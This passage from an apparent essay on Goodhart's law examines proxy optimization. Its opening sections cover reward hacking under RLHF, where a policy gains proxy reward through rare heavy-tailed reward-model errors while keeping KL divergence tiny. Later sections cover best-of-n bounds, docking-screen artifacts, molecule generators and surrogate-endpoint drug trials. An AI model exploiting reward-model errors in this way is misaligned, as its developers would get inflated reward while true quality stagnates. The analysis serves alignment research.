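A similar reversal occurs when very large errors are more common than very large true values, even if no artifact wins every time. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)$ goes to infinity for every $t>0$. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, but the normal distribution doesn't.

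Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, where the true value is standard normal and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. The error exceeds 10 in about one in 1,000 candidates. Both parts exceed 5 in about two in a billion, and the true value exceeds 10 in about one in $10^{23}$. A candidate that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

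*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. Then, as the threshold on the proxy rises, the average true value of the candidates above it approaches the population average. The same happens to the average true value of the top-scoring candidate among n as n grows. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the average true value instead rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

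Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on the true value. With independent errors, a higher true value never makes it harder to clear the threshold, so the worst selection can do is gain nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which extra optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies.

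### What heavy tails do under a KL constraint

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy close to responses on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high reward $t$ that the reference policy exceeds with tiny probability $\bar F(t)$. Raise that probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and leave the relative probabilities of responses unchanged on each side of the threshold. Since these rare responses are worth at least $t$ each, average reward goes up by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is at most about

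$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. This doesn't happen with an exponential tail, because the logarithm then grows in proportion to $t$.

Suppose the reward has the $x^{-3}$ tail from the last example. A policy that exceeds a reward of 100 in 1% of its responses, instead of one in a million, gains about 1.5 in average reward with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. A policy that exceeds 10,000 in one response out of 10,000 gains the same amount with only 0.002 nats. If the reward were normal with the same variance, that gain would require at least 1.5 nats, by Mroueh's bound. The second policy is identical to the reference policy 99.99% of the time, so users would see almost no difference, even though the average proxy reward improves greatly. If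 the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a small KL divergence.

The result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The researchers think training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which could still improve the true outcome. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL, because a policy that reaches the cap can still gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up ordinary quality to stay under the cap. They support this concern with a toy model, not a proof. The positive results also depend on assumptions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-regularized learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

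The same loophole doesn't exist for best-of-n, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that its average proxy reward grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But the bound applies only to the proxy reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent, a large enough n still erases the entire gain in the true outcome.

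Zhang and colleagues also tested heavy-tailed proxy scores in training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured gold reward with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would have had no effect on best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward of the policies trained on the transformed scores rose and then collapsed. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare response much more likely, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off.

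The experiment supports the idea that the size of extreme rewards matters in training even when they are ranked correctly. It is weaker evidence that Rényi divergence is a better measure than KL. The researchers used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than KL, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

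The main objection to applying these theorems is that it is hard to establish how heavy the tails of real errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best one found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The paper concludes that these reward models appear light-tailed, and Zhang and colleagues also describe common open models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

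If so, heavy tails are unlikely to explain the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in their experiments depended on the true reward, but also allows that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Dependence can produce a reversal without heavy tails, as an example from the same paper shows. True value is standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet the average true value of candidates scoring above 0 is 0.56, and for thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 it is 0.74, 0.57 and 0.34. The highest scores go mostly to mediocre candidates, because only they can get a lucky error. (The paper gives the limit for very high thresholds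 as 0. It is actually 1, because the largest scores favour the top of the noisy range, but true value still stops short of the unlimited rise that independence would allow.)

Bounded scores can't have heavy tails in this sense, but they don't prevent reversals. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scaled proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as n increased. *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, which is a different property from the one in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Tail heaviness in this second sense varied widely across 500 prompts, so a single figure for a whole reward model may hide large differences between prompts. They measured it with the Hill estimator, which uses only the highest scores in a sample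 and which they warn can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

Larger samples are of limited help. The tests on Starling measured the distribution of the reward, because measuring the error requires knowing the true value of each response. A light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error, but a sample provides little information about events so rare that they are unlikely to appear in it. If one response in 100,000 were an artifact, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of missing it. The largest best-of-n pool Gao and colleagues tested, with n = 60,000, would have a 45% chance of containing at least one.

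## Evidence from screening drug candidates

The largest computational screens for new drugs cover more than ten billion molecules, about 200,000 times as many candidates as the largest best-of-n pool that Gao and colleagues tested. A pool of that size contains artifacts even if they are extremely rare. Chemists can make the top-scoring molecules and test them in a laboratory.

### Docking scores and library size

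Docking is a computer simulation of how a small molecule might fit into a protein. The program tries the molecule in many positions and shapes, often hundreds of thousands, and estimates how strongly it would bind in each. The strongest predicted binding becomes the molecule's score, which is the proxy. The true outcome is a laboratory test of whether the molecule binds to the protein or, if the protein is an enzyme, blocks it. Researchers usually report a hit rate, the share of tested molecules that work below a chosen concentration.

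Until about 2016, researchers mostly docked the 3.5 million or so molecules that suppliers had in stock. Suppliers now also list billions of molecules that they have never made but could make to order. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, measured how this growth affects scores. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. From these they drew random subsets of many sizes, starting at 100,000 molecules, and looked at the 5,000 best scores in each. Above a million molecules, every tenfold increase in library size improved these scores by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. (In the normal model, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so docking scores seem to have a somewhat longer tail.)

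The very best scores improved even faster, because errors in the scoring program had inflated many of them. The researchers found these errors when they inspected the top molecules. Some had been bent into shapes that would strain a real molecule. Others had the wrong electric charges on their atoms, or hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. This last error affected more than 98 of the top 100 molecules when the researchers docked 1.3 billion against the σ2 receptor. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000 molecules.

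The scoring program is hard to fix because the artifacts differ from protein to protein and are too rare to show up in the control tests that researchers run before a large screen. Lyu and colleagues suggest a cruder remedy, which is to test some lower-ranked molecules as well as the top scorers. In a simulation like the rare-artifact calculation in the previous section, they picked 20 molecules from each of five rank bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

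They identified the artifacts by inspection, so their paper doesn't show how badly such molecules do in the laboratory. Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, describes an experiment that tested this. Researchers rescored top-ranked molecules with a second kind of calculation, which makes different errors, and flagged the outliers as possible artifacts. They then had 128 very high-scoring molecules made and tested against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. None of the 39 flagged molecules worked at the highest concentration tested, while 51 of the other 89 did. The true hit rate for flagged molecules is therefore unlikely to be above about 7%. In earlier data on nine proteins, however, the second calculation had wrongly flagged one potent molecule for each of three proteins.

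### Why larger libraries still gave higher hit rates

In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate was roughly double that of an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, of which researchers had tested 44, and the best inhibitors were more potent. If artifacts crowd the top of the ranking as libraries grow, we might expect the hit rate to fall instead.

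*Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the work, gives the figures behind the doubling. The smaller screen had five hits in 44 tests (11.4%). In the larger one, 290 of the 1,296 well-behaved molecules near the top of the ranking were hits (22.4%). With only 44 tests, the smaller screen's true hit rate could be from about 5% to 24%, so these two figures alone do not establish an improvement. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their own results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred molecules. But they had also tested molecules much further down the ranking than the earlier team had. According to the commentary, when 44 molecules are taken from each screen, the hit rate is 47.7% in the larger screen and 11.4% in the smaller, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

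In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026), Mailhot, Holland and colleagues from the same laboratory searched 13.2 billion molecules for AmpC inhibitors. They docked only the 360 million with a negative charge, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. Of the 241 high-ranking molecules they tested, 106 were hits.

| Library size | Molecules counted | Hit rate | Share of the library in its top 100 | Selecting only the top 100 (nats) |
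|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 11% | 1 in 1 million | 13.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 22% | 1 in 17 million | 16.6 |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 44% | 1 in 132 million | 18.7 |

The last two columns, calculated from the library sizes, explain most of the apparent conflict. A rule such as "test the top 100" selects a more extreme slice of the library as the library grows, and artifacts sit in that slice. None of these teams followed such a rule. Mailhot and colleagues accepted any molecule in roughly the top 1 in 250,000, which gave them 50,165 candidates. They removed those with poorly matched hydrogen bonds, grouped similar molecules, discarded those that resembled known inhibitors, and inspected the rest by eye before ordering 303.

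A larger library therefore gave them more high-scoring molecules to choose from, and the further checks removed many whose scores were misleadingly high. Lyu and colleagues' warning concerns selecting molecules by the proxy alone, without such checks.

The rise from 22% to 44% also overstates the effect of library size, because the two teams sampled different parts of the ranking. Mailhot and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 187 tested molecules from each screen. By a stricter potency standard, the larger library produced 27 hits and the smaller one 11. Score rank was still a poor guide to potency. The strongest inhibitor from the 1.7-billion-molecule screen ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested, so the comparison did not include it.

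### Hit rates near the top of the ranking

To compare screens of different sizes, Mailhot and colleagues converted each molecule's rank into a fraction of the library. They plotted hit rate against this fraction for three earlier screens, covering AmpC, the σ2 receptor and the D4 dopamine receptor. Hit rates rose towards the top of the ranking and were highest at around the top 1 in 100,000. In their experience, artifacts start to appear beyond about the top 1 in a million. For D4 and σ2, Lyu and colleagues describe the curve as S-shaped, with hit rates levelling off among the best scores.

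On this evidence, hit rates level off as docking scores improve within the tested range, and probably fall beyond it. The fall is less well measured because chemists discard suspicious molecules before paying for them to be made, so published hit rates for the highest scores describe a filtered group. The best evidence on unfiltered molecules is the 39 failures among flagged AmpC candidates and the σ2 list with its 98 misplaced-hydrogen errors. A laboratory could settle the matter by testing the top few hundred molecules from a billion-molecule screen without filtering them first, but it would expect to spend most of the money on molecules that fail.

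AmpC may also be an unusually easy case. It is the laboratory's model enzyme, and the requirement for a negative charge removes many bad candidates at once. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, more than 96% of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group had a negative charge, and most of the others were artifacts. Artifacts were a far larger problem at the σ2 receptor.

A screen against a different protein gave a more mixed result. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked 7 million molecules in one campaign and 2.6 billion in another. They found 6 hits in 34 tests from the small library and 49 in 290 from the large one, about 17% both times. The large library's hits were much more potent, and its best hit bound over 14 times as strongly as the small library's best. They also report higher hit rates for the large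 library among the best scores. However, they used a different receptor shape in each campaign, and with only 34 tests, the small library's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%.

That study also shows that a binding test can give false positives. Eight of the 34 molecules from the small library first appeared to bind, but two of them were forming clumps, which can disturb many different proteins. Without a separate check for clumping, the researchers would have reported a hit rate of 24% instead of 17%.

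### Generators that learn the scoring model's mistakes

A docking library is a fixed list, so any molecules in it with undeserved high scores are there by chance. A molecule generator adjusts its proposals based on the scores of earlier ones, which is closer to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n sampling. If some feature earns an undeserved high score, the generator will produce more molecules with that feature.

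In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested how far such generators exploit the specific model that scores them. They split the known data on a drug target in half and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active. The first classifier learned from one half, and the generators optimized its score. The second learned from the same half but started from a different random seed. The third learned from the other half. Since all three predict the same property, a truly better molecule should score higher on all of them.

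The optimized score climbed well above the scores from the two control classifiers. The gap between the first and second classifiers can only come from chance differences in training, because they had the same data. The further gap between the second and third comes from peculiarities of the half of the data that the generator was indirectly optimizing against. A developer can use this design to detect the problem without making any molecules, but it will not detect a mistake that all three classifiers share, because their scores will rise together.

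The same paper shows that a generator can score well on other measures even if it would be no use to a chemist. Researchers often judge generators by whether their molecules are chemically valid, new and similar overall to known molecules. Renz and colleagues built a trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, and it did very well on these measures.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) dispute this explanation. They found that even before any optimization, molecules in the original data that scored highly on the first classifier tended to score lower on the control classifiers. With better-suited predictive models, generated molecules had high optimized and control scores. The researchers conclude that the predictive models were at fault, not the generators.

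This objection affects how to interpret the shortfall. If the proxy and the true outcome were only weakly related before optimization, a large gap between their scores afterwards may be no larger than we should have expected. The gap that Renz and colleagues found is therefore an unreliable measure of how much damage the search did. It is still a good measure of the risk to a developer who takes the proxy score at face value, as people commonly do with these models.

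More recently, Yoshizawa and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, optimized several predicted properties of possible cancer drugs at once. Their method accepts a molecule only if it is similar enough to the training data of every scoring model, and it adjusts how strict each of these limits is. The resulting molecules had high predicted values within the range where the predictions should be reliable, and one was an approved drug. The limits work somewhat like a KL penalty, but they measure distance from the scoring model's training data instead of from the reference policy. This distance is more relevant if the concern is that the scoring model's predictions are unreliable for unfamiliar molecules. Recovering one approved drug is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the new molecules would work.

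### Antiarrhythmic drugs from CAPS to CAST

Binding to a protein is itself a proxy for helping a patient. Few selection processes have ended in a large trial that counted deaths. The best-known example involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, although no trial had shown that this saved lives.

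The Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS) compared four of these drugs and a placebo in 502 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Its investigators published the results in 1988. They counted a treatment as effective if it cut extra beats by at least 70% and runs of several extra beats by at least 90%. Suppression rates on the first treatment were:

| Treatment | Patients with effective suppression |
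|---|---|
| Flecainide | 83% |
| Encainide | 79% |
| Moricizine | 66% |
| Imipramine | 52% |
| Placebo | 37% |

The placebo figure is high because the number of extra heartbeats varies a lot from day to day. The study admitted patients with high counts, so many of them would have had a lower count next time whatever they took. This effect, known as regressional Goodhart, inflated every figure in the table, and the placebo group allowed the investigators to see it. However, CAPS was far too small to test whether the drugs affected survival.

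The main study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), dropped imipramine, kept the other three drugs, and used the CAPS ranking to decide the order of treatment. Most patients began with encainide or flecainide, and doctors moved to moricizine if the first drug failed. Each drug came in two doses, and doctors tried different drugs and doses until one cut the patient's extra beats by at least 80% and runs of extra beats by at least 90%.

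Only patients who reached this target entered the main randomized comparison, in which they received either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. By the 1989 preliminary report, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had qualified. Because the first-choice drugs worked so often, 84% of those who qualified went into the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo. Doctors chose each patient's drug without a placebo group, so some patients probably qualified through ordinary variation in their heartbeats.

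The investigators had planned the trial to detect a 30% fall in deaths from arrhythmia. They stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because deaths had risen. Echt and colleagues (1991) gave the full results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk |
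|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 | |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

In less than a year, about one extra patient died for every 21 treated. The proxy had responded well in these patients, so poor suppression cannot explain the extra deaths.

CAST involved four acts of selection: choosing three drugs out of four, putting the best suppressors first, finding a drug and dose for each patient, and keeping the patients who responded. Expressed in nats, this is very little pressure. Dropping one drug in four amounts to 0.29 nats, and so does dropping one patient in four. Choosing among six combinations of drug and dose, which also covers the order of treatment, can add at most 1.79. The total is below 2.4 nats, about the same as best-of-28 and far below the 18.7 nats of taking the top 100 from 13.2 billion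 molecules. (The drug companies had selected these compounds earlier, and that pressure is not in the total.)

The amount of selection is a poor predictor of the amount of harm. A docking artifact can rank first only when the pool of compounds is large enough to contain one. In CAST, however, the two drugs that best suppressed extra beats could also trigger fatal arrhythmias, and selecting from only a handful of drugs was enough to expose hundreds of patients to them.

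CAST-II, a follow-up trial of moricizine reported in 1992, separated the drug's effect from the selection of patients. For the first two weeks, patients received either a low dose of moricizine or no active treatment, before anyone knew whether the drug suppressed their extra beats. In that period, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the other group. CAST could not have detected this harm, because patients who died while doctors were still looking for an effective drug never entered the randomized comparison. Over the longer term, among patients who had responded to moricizine, deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia differed little between the groups, with 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo.

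*Association between ease of suppression of ventricular arrhythmia and survival* (Goldstein et al., 1995) reports that CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Easy suppression was partly a sign of a healthier heart. A doctor who compared responders with non-responders would therefore have found that responders lived longer and could have credited the drug, even while it was killing some of them. Suppression helped predict which patients would survive, but this made it a misleading basis for choosing their treatment.

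### CETP inhibitors and HDL cholesterol

The CETP inhibitors come closer to a test of predictive validity across candidates, because several companies developed drugs with the same target and ran large outcome trials. CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Blocking it raises HDL, often called good cholesterol, and the more potent drugs also lower LDL, the harmful kind. *High-density lipoprotein cholesterol and cardiovascular disease* (Gordon and colleagues, 1989) had reported that, in four American studies, each extra milligram of HDL per decilitre was associated with about 2% less coronary heart disease in men and 3% less in women.

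*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported the first large trial. The drug raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, yet increased both cardiovascular events and deaths. It also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Other companies hoped that these effects were specific to torcetrapib and that another drug without them would work.

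Schwartz and colleagues (2012) tested a weaker drug in *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*. Lincoff and colleagues (2017) tested a much stronger one in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*. The REVEAL Collaborative Group (2017) reported the largest trial in *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*, which followed patients for about four years. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means fewer cardiovascular events on the drug than on placebo.

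| Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 31–40% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 104% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 133% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |

Evacetrapib raised HDL the most of these four drugs, so selecting by HDL would have favored it, but it had no measurable effect on events. The drug with the second-highest rise was the only one that helped, and the drug with the third-highest did harm. Four drugs are too few to estimate a correlation, and the trials differed in their patients and length, but the results show that HDL is not a safe basis for choosing between CETP inhibitors. The table can't be read as a dose-response curve, because each row is a different molecule with its own side effects.

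Even the successful drug, anacetrapib, reduced coronary risk far less than its effect on HDL would predict. It raised HDL by 43 milligrams per decilitre. If each milligram lowered the remaining risk by 2%, the increase would have cut coronary disease by 58%, but the trial found a 9% reduction in major coronary events. The 58% is not a careful forecast, because it applies Gordon and colleagues' 2% figure far beyond ordinary HDL levels. The REVEAL researchers found that the drug's effect on other, harmful forms of cholesterol could account for the benefit.

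Genetic evidence suggests that the link between HDL and heart attacks was misleading even at ordinary HDL levels. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied people who inherit a variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL itself protected the heart, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. People with high HDL tend to be healthier for other reasons, and a drug that raises HDL doesn't give patients those advantages.

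The developers of obicetrapib, the newest drug in the class, present it mainly as a way to lower LDL, for which the evidence of benefit is much stronger than for raising HDL. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (Nicholls et al., 2025) reports the BROADWAY trial of 2,530 patients, in which the drug lowered LDL by 33% relative to placebo after 12 weeks and more than doubled HDL. There were also fewer cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 0.79, but the confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.15 includes both a large benefit and a modest harm. Evacetrapib had lowered LDL by 31% without preventing events in a trial almost five times larger, so a good LDL result doesn't show that a drug in this class prevents events either. When the BROADWAY results appeared, a trial called PREVAIL was still following more than 9,500 patients to find out whether obicetrapib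 prevents heart attacks and strokes.

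## Evidence from giving more of a treatment

The CETP trials tested different molecules, each with its own side effects. Trials that randomize patients to more or less of the same treatment avoid part of this problem. Trials that randomize them to a higher or lower target for the same marker also do, although doctors may then use several drugs to reach it. Most of these trials have only two arms, which is too few to locate a turning point.

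### Statins and LDL cholesterol

Across the range that researchers have tested, lowering LDL cholesterol (the proxy) further with statins has continued to reduce heart attacks and strokes (the true outcome). Statins make the liver remove more LDL cholesterol from the blood. In *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (Baigent, Blackwell and colleagues, 2010), the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled the individual records of about 170,000 people from 26 trials. In the 21 trials that compared a statin with a control treatment, LDL was 1.07 mmol/L lower on the statin after a year. For each mmol/L of reduction, there were 21% fewer major vascular events (heart attacks, coronary deaths, strokes and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart).

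The remaining five trials compared intensive with standard statin treatment. Participants averaged 2.53 mmol/L of LDL on standard treatment, and intensive treatment lowered this by another 0.51. At the rate seen in the 21 controlled trials, the extra reduction should have prevented about 11% of vascular events. It prevented 15% (95% interval 11% to 18%), which matched or slightly exceeded the prediction. People whose LDL was already below 2 mmol/L also benefited, with an estimated 29% fewer events per mmol/L of reduction, but this estimate is imprecise (99% interval 2% to 48%). Across all 26 trials, each mmol/L of reduction lowered vascular events by 22% and deaths from any cause by 10%.

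The benefit of a statin flattens as the dose rises, because the reduction in LDL flattens. One of the five trials, TNT, randomized 10,001 people to 80 mg or 10 mg of atorvastatin. Eight times the dose lowered LDL by only a further 0.62 mmol/L, and vascular events fell from 5.4% to 4.0% a year. Each unit of LDL reduction brought as much benefit as before, but took a larger increase in dose to achieve. A plot of events against dose would therefore show diminishing returns, which could be mistaken for LDL losing its value as a proxy.

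The 22% figure is an average over people with very different levels of risk. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* gives the Collaboration's 2012 estimates by risk level. A reduction of 1 mmol/L lowered events by 39% in people with an annual risk below 1%, but by only about 17% in those with an annual risk above 6%. A developer who applied the rate from one population to another could therefore see a much smaller benefit than predicted, even if the dose stayed the same.

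### Higher haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys release too little erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Patients become anaemic, so doctors give them manufactured versions, such as epoetin. They track the effect by measuring haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells take up. One gram of haemoglobin per decilitre corresponds to about three percentage points of haematocrit. Observational studies had linked higher haemoglobin with fewer deaths and heart complications, so many doctors expected patients to do better at a normal level than at a partly corrected one.

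Three large trials tested this. The Normal Hematocrit Trial enrolled dialysis patients with heart disease (first reported in Besarab, 1998, *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values*). CHOIR enrolled patients who were not yet on dialysis, and its investigators expected the higher target to prevent deaths and heart complications (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006, *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*). TREAT compared darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin, with placebo, and placebo patients received the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL (Pfeffer and colleagues, 2009, *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease*).

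| Trial | Patients | Target | Haemoglobin reached (g/dL) | Patients with a main event | Risk or hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit | 1,265 | Haematocrit 42% vs 30% | 12.6 vs 10.3 | 33% vs 27% | 1.28 (1.06–1.56) |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 vs 11.3 g/dL | 12.6 vs 11.3 | 17.5% vs 13.5% | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | 13 g/dL vs placebo | 12.5 vs 10.6 | 31% vs 30% | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

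The Normal Hematocrit Trial's main outcome was death or a non-fatal heart attack. CHOIR and TREAT also counted strokes and heart failure, and TREAT added hospital stays for poor blood flow to the heart. The proxy rose as planned in every trial, but the main outcome did not improve in any of them. In TREAT, the main outcome was nearly as common in both groups, but 101 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo.

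The harm in the Normal Hematocrit Trial took years to become clear. The 1998 paper gave a risk ratio of 1.3 with an interval of 0.9 to 1.9, which looks inconclusive. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared that paper with the full report filed with the FDA. The investigators had widened the interval to allow for their interim looks at the data, but the paper did not explain that it was a 99.9% interval. The ordinary 95% interval excludes 1. By Coyne's account, assignment to the higher target also raised the risk of death by 27% (4% to 54%) and led to more hospital stays. Meanwhile, a US guideline panel recommended a target of 11 to 12 g/dL in 2000, and an update raised the upper limit to 13.

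CHOIR's result is less secure than its interval suggests. Patients in the higher-target arm were more likely to have a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery, and *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* recounts a criticism that they also had worse heart failure at the start. Also, 38% of patients left the study early without having an event. But other trials found differences in the same direction. In *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006), a trial of 603 patients, 58 had a cardiovascular event with a target of 13 to 15 g/dL and 47 with a target of 10.5 to 11.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) combined the Normal Hematocrit Trial with eight later ones and found more deaths and more clotting events at higher targets.

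Whether this is a reversal depends on what counts as the true outcome. The trials establish that survival falls between the lower and higher targets, but no trial here establishes that it rises first, so survival could start falling with any treatment at all. If the true outcome includes avoiding transfusions, treatment has a clear benefit that could be lost at higher targets. In TREAT, 15% of patients on the drug needed a transfusion, against 25% on placebo. On that broader measure, a reversal is most plausible, with a turning point somewhere below 13 g/dL. The Renal Association, the UK society of kidney doctors, adopted a compromise of this kind in its anaemia guideline, asking clinics to audit how many of their patients have haemoglobin between 10 and 12 g/dL.

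### Assigned levels and achieved levels

Within each arm of the Normal Hematocrit Trial, patients with higher haematocrit were less likely to die. Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* reports a 30% lower risk of death for every ten points of haematocrit. Median haematocrit was about seven points higher in the higher-target arm than in the other arm. If higher haematocrit had caused the lower risk, the higher target should have cut deaths by about a fifth, but more patients died in the higher-target arm.

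A patient's haemoglobin depends on both the treatment target and the patient's health. Inflammation, infection and bleeding weaken the response to epoetin and make death more likely. Patients who reach a high level are therefore healthier on average than those who don't.

Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial are robust and half are frail. With a low haemoglobin target, the robust patients reach 11.5 g/dL and 10% of them die, while the frail patients reach 10.5 g/dL and 30% die. With a high target, the robust patients reach 13.5 g/dL and 13% die, while the frail patients reach 12 g/dL and 35% die. Within each arm, patients with higher haemoglobin die much less often, but the higher target increases mortality in both groups and raises overall mortality from 20% to 24%.

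The dosing rules in such trials make comparisons within arms even harder to interpret. In CHOIR, according to its *Supplementary Appendix* (2006), everyone began on 10,000 units of epoetin a week. Doctors then adjusted the dose to each patient's haemoglobin, up to 20,000 units, so a poor responder could have low haemoglobin, a high dose and a serious illness all at once.

Leaving out patients who missed their target creates the same problem. PREDICT, a trial of darbepoetin alfa, a drug like epoetin, in kidney patients without diabetes, randomized 239 people to a hemoglobin target of 11 to 13 g/dL and 240 to a target of 9 to 11. The higher target did not protect their kidneys. But *Higher hemoglobin levels using darbepoetin alfa and kidney outcomes* reports that when the investigators left out patients who were off target, the higher group seemed to have 36% fewer kidney failures and related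 events. The exclusions removed 43% of the higher group and 29% of the lower one. The remaining groups were no longer comparable, and patients probably had to be healthier to reach the higher target.

The Normal Hematocrit investigators made this mistake with quality of life. Coyne found that their 1998 paper reported higher quality-of-life scores in patients who achieved higher haemoglobin, but left out the randomized comparison, in which physical function did not improve.

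### Intensive glucose lowering in ACCORD

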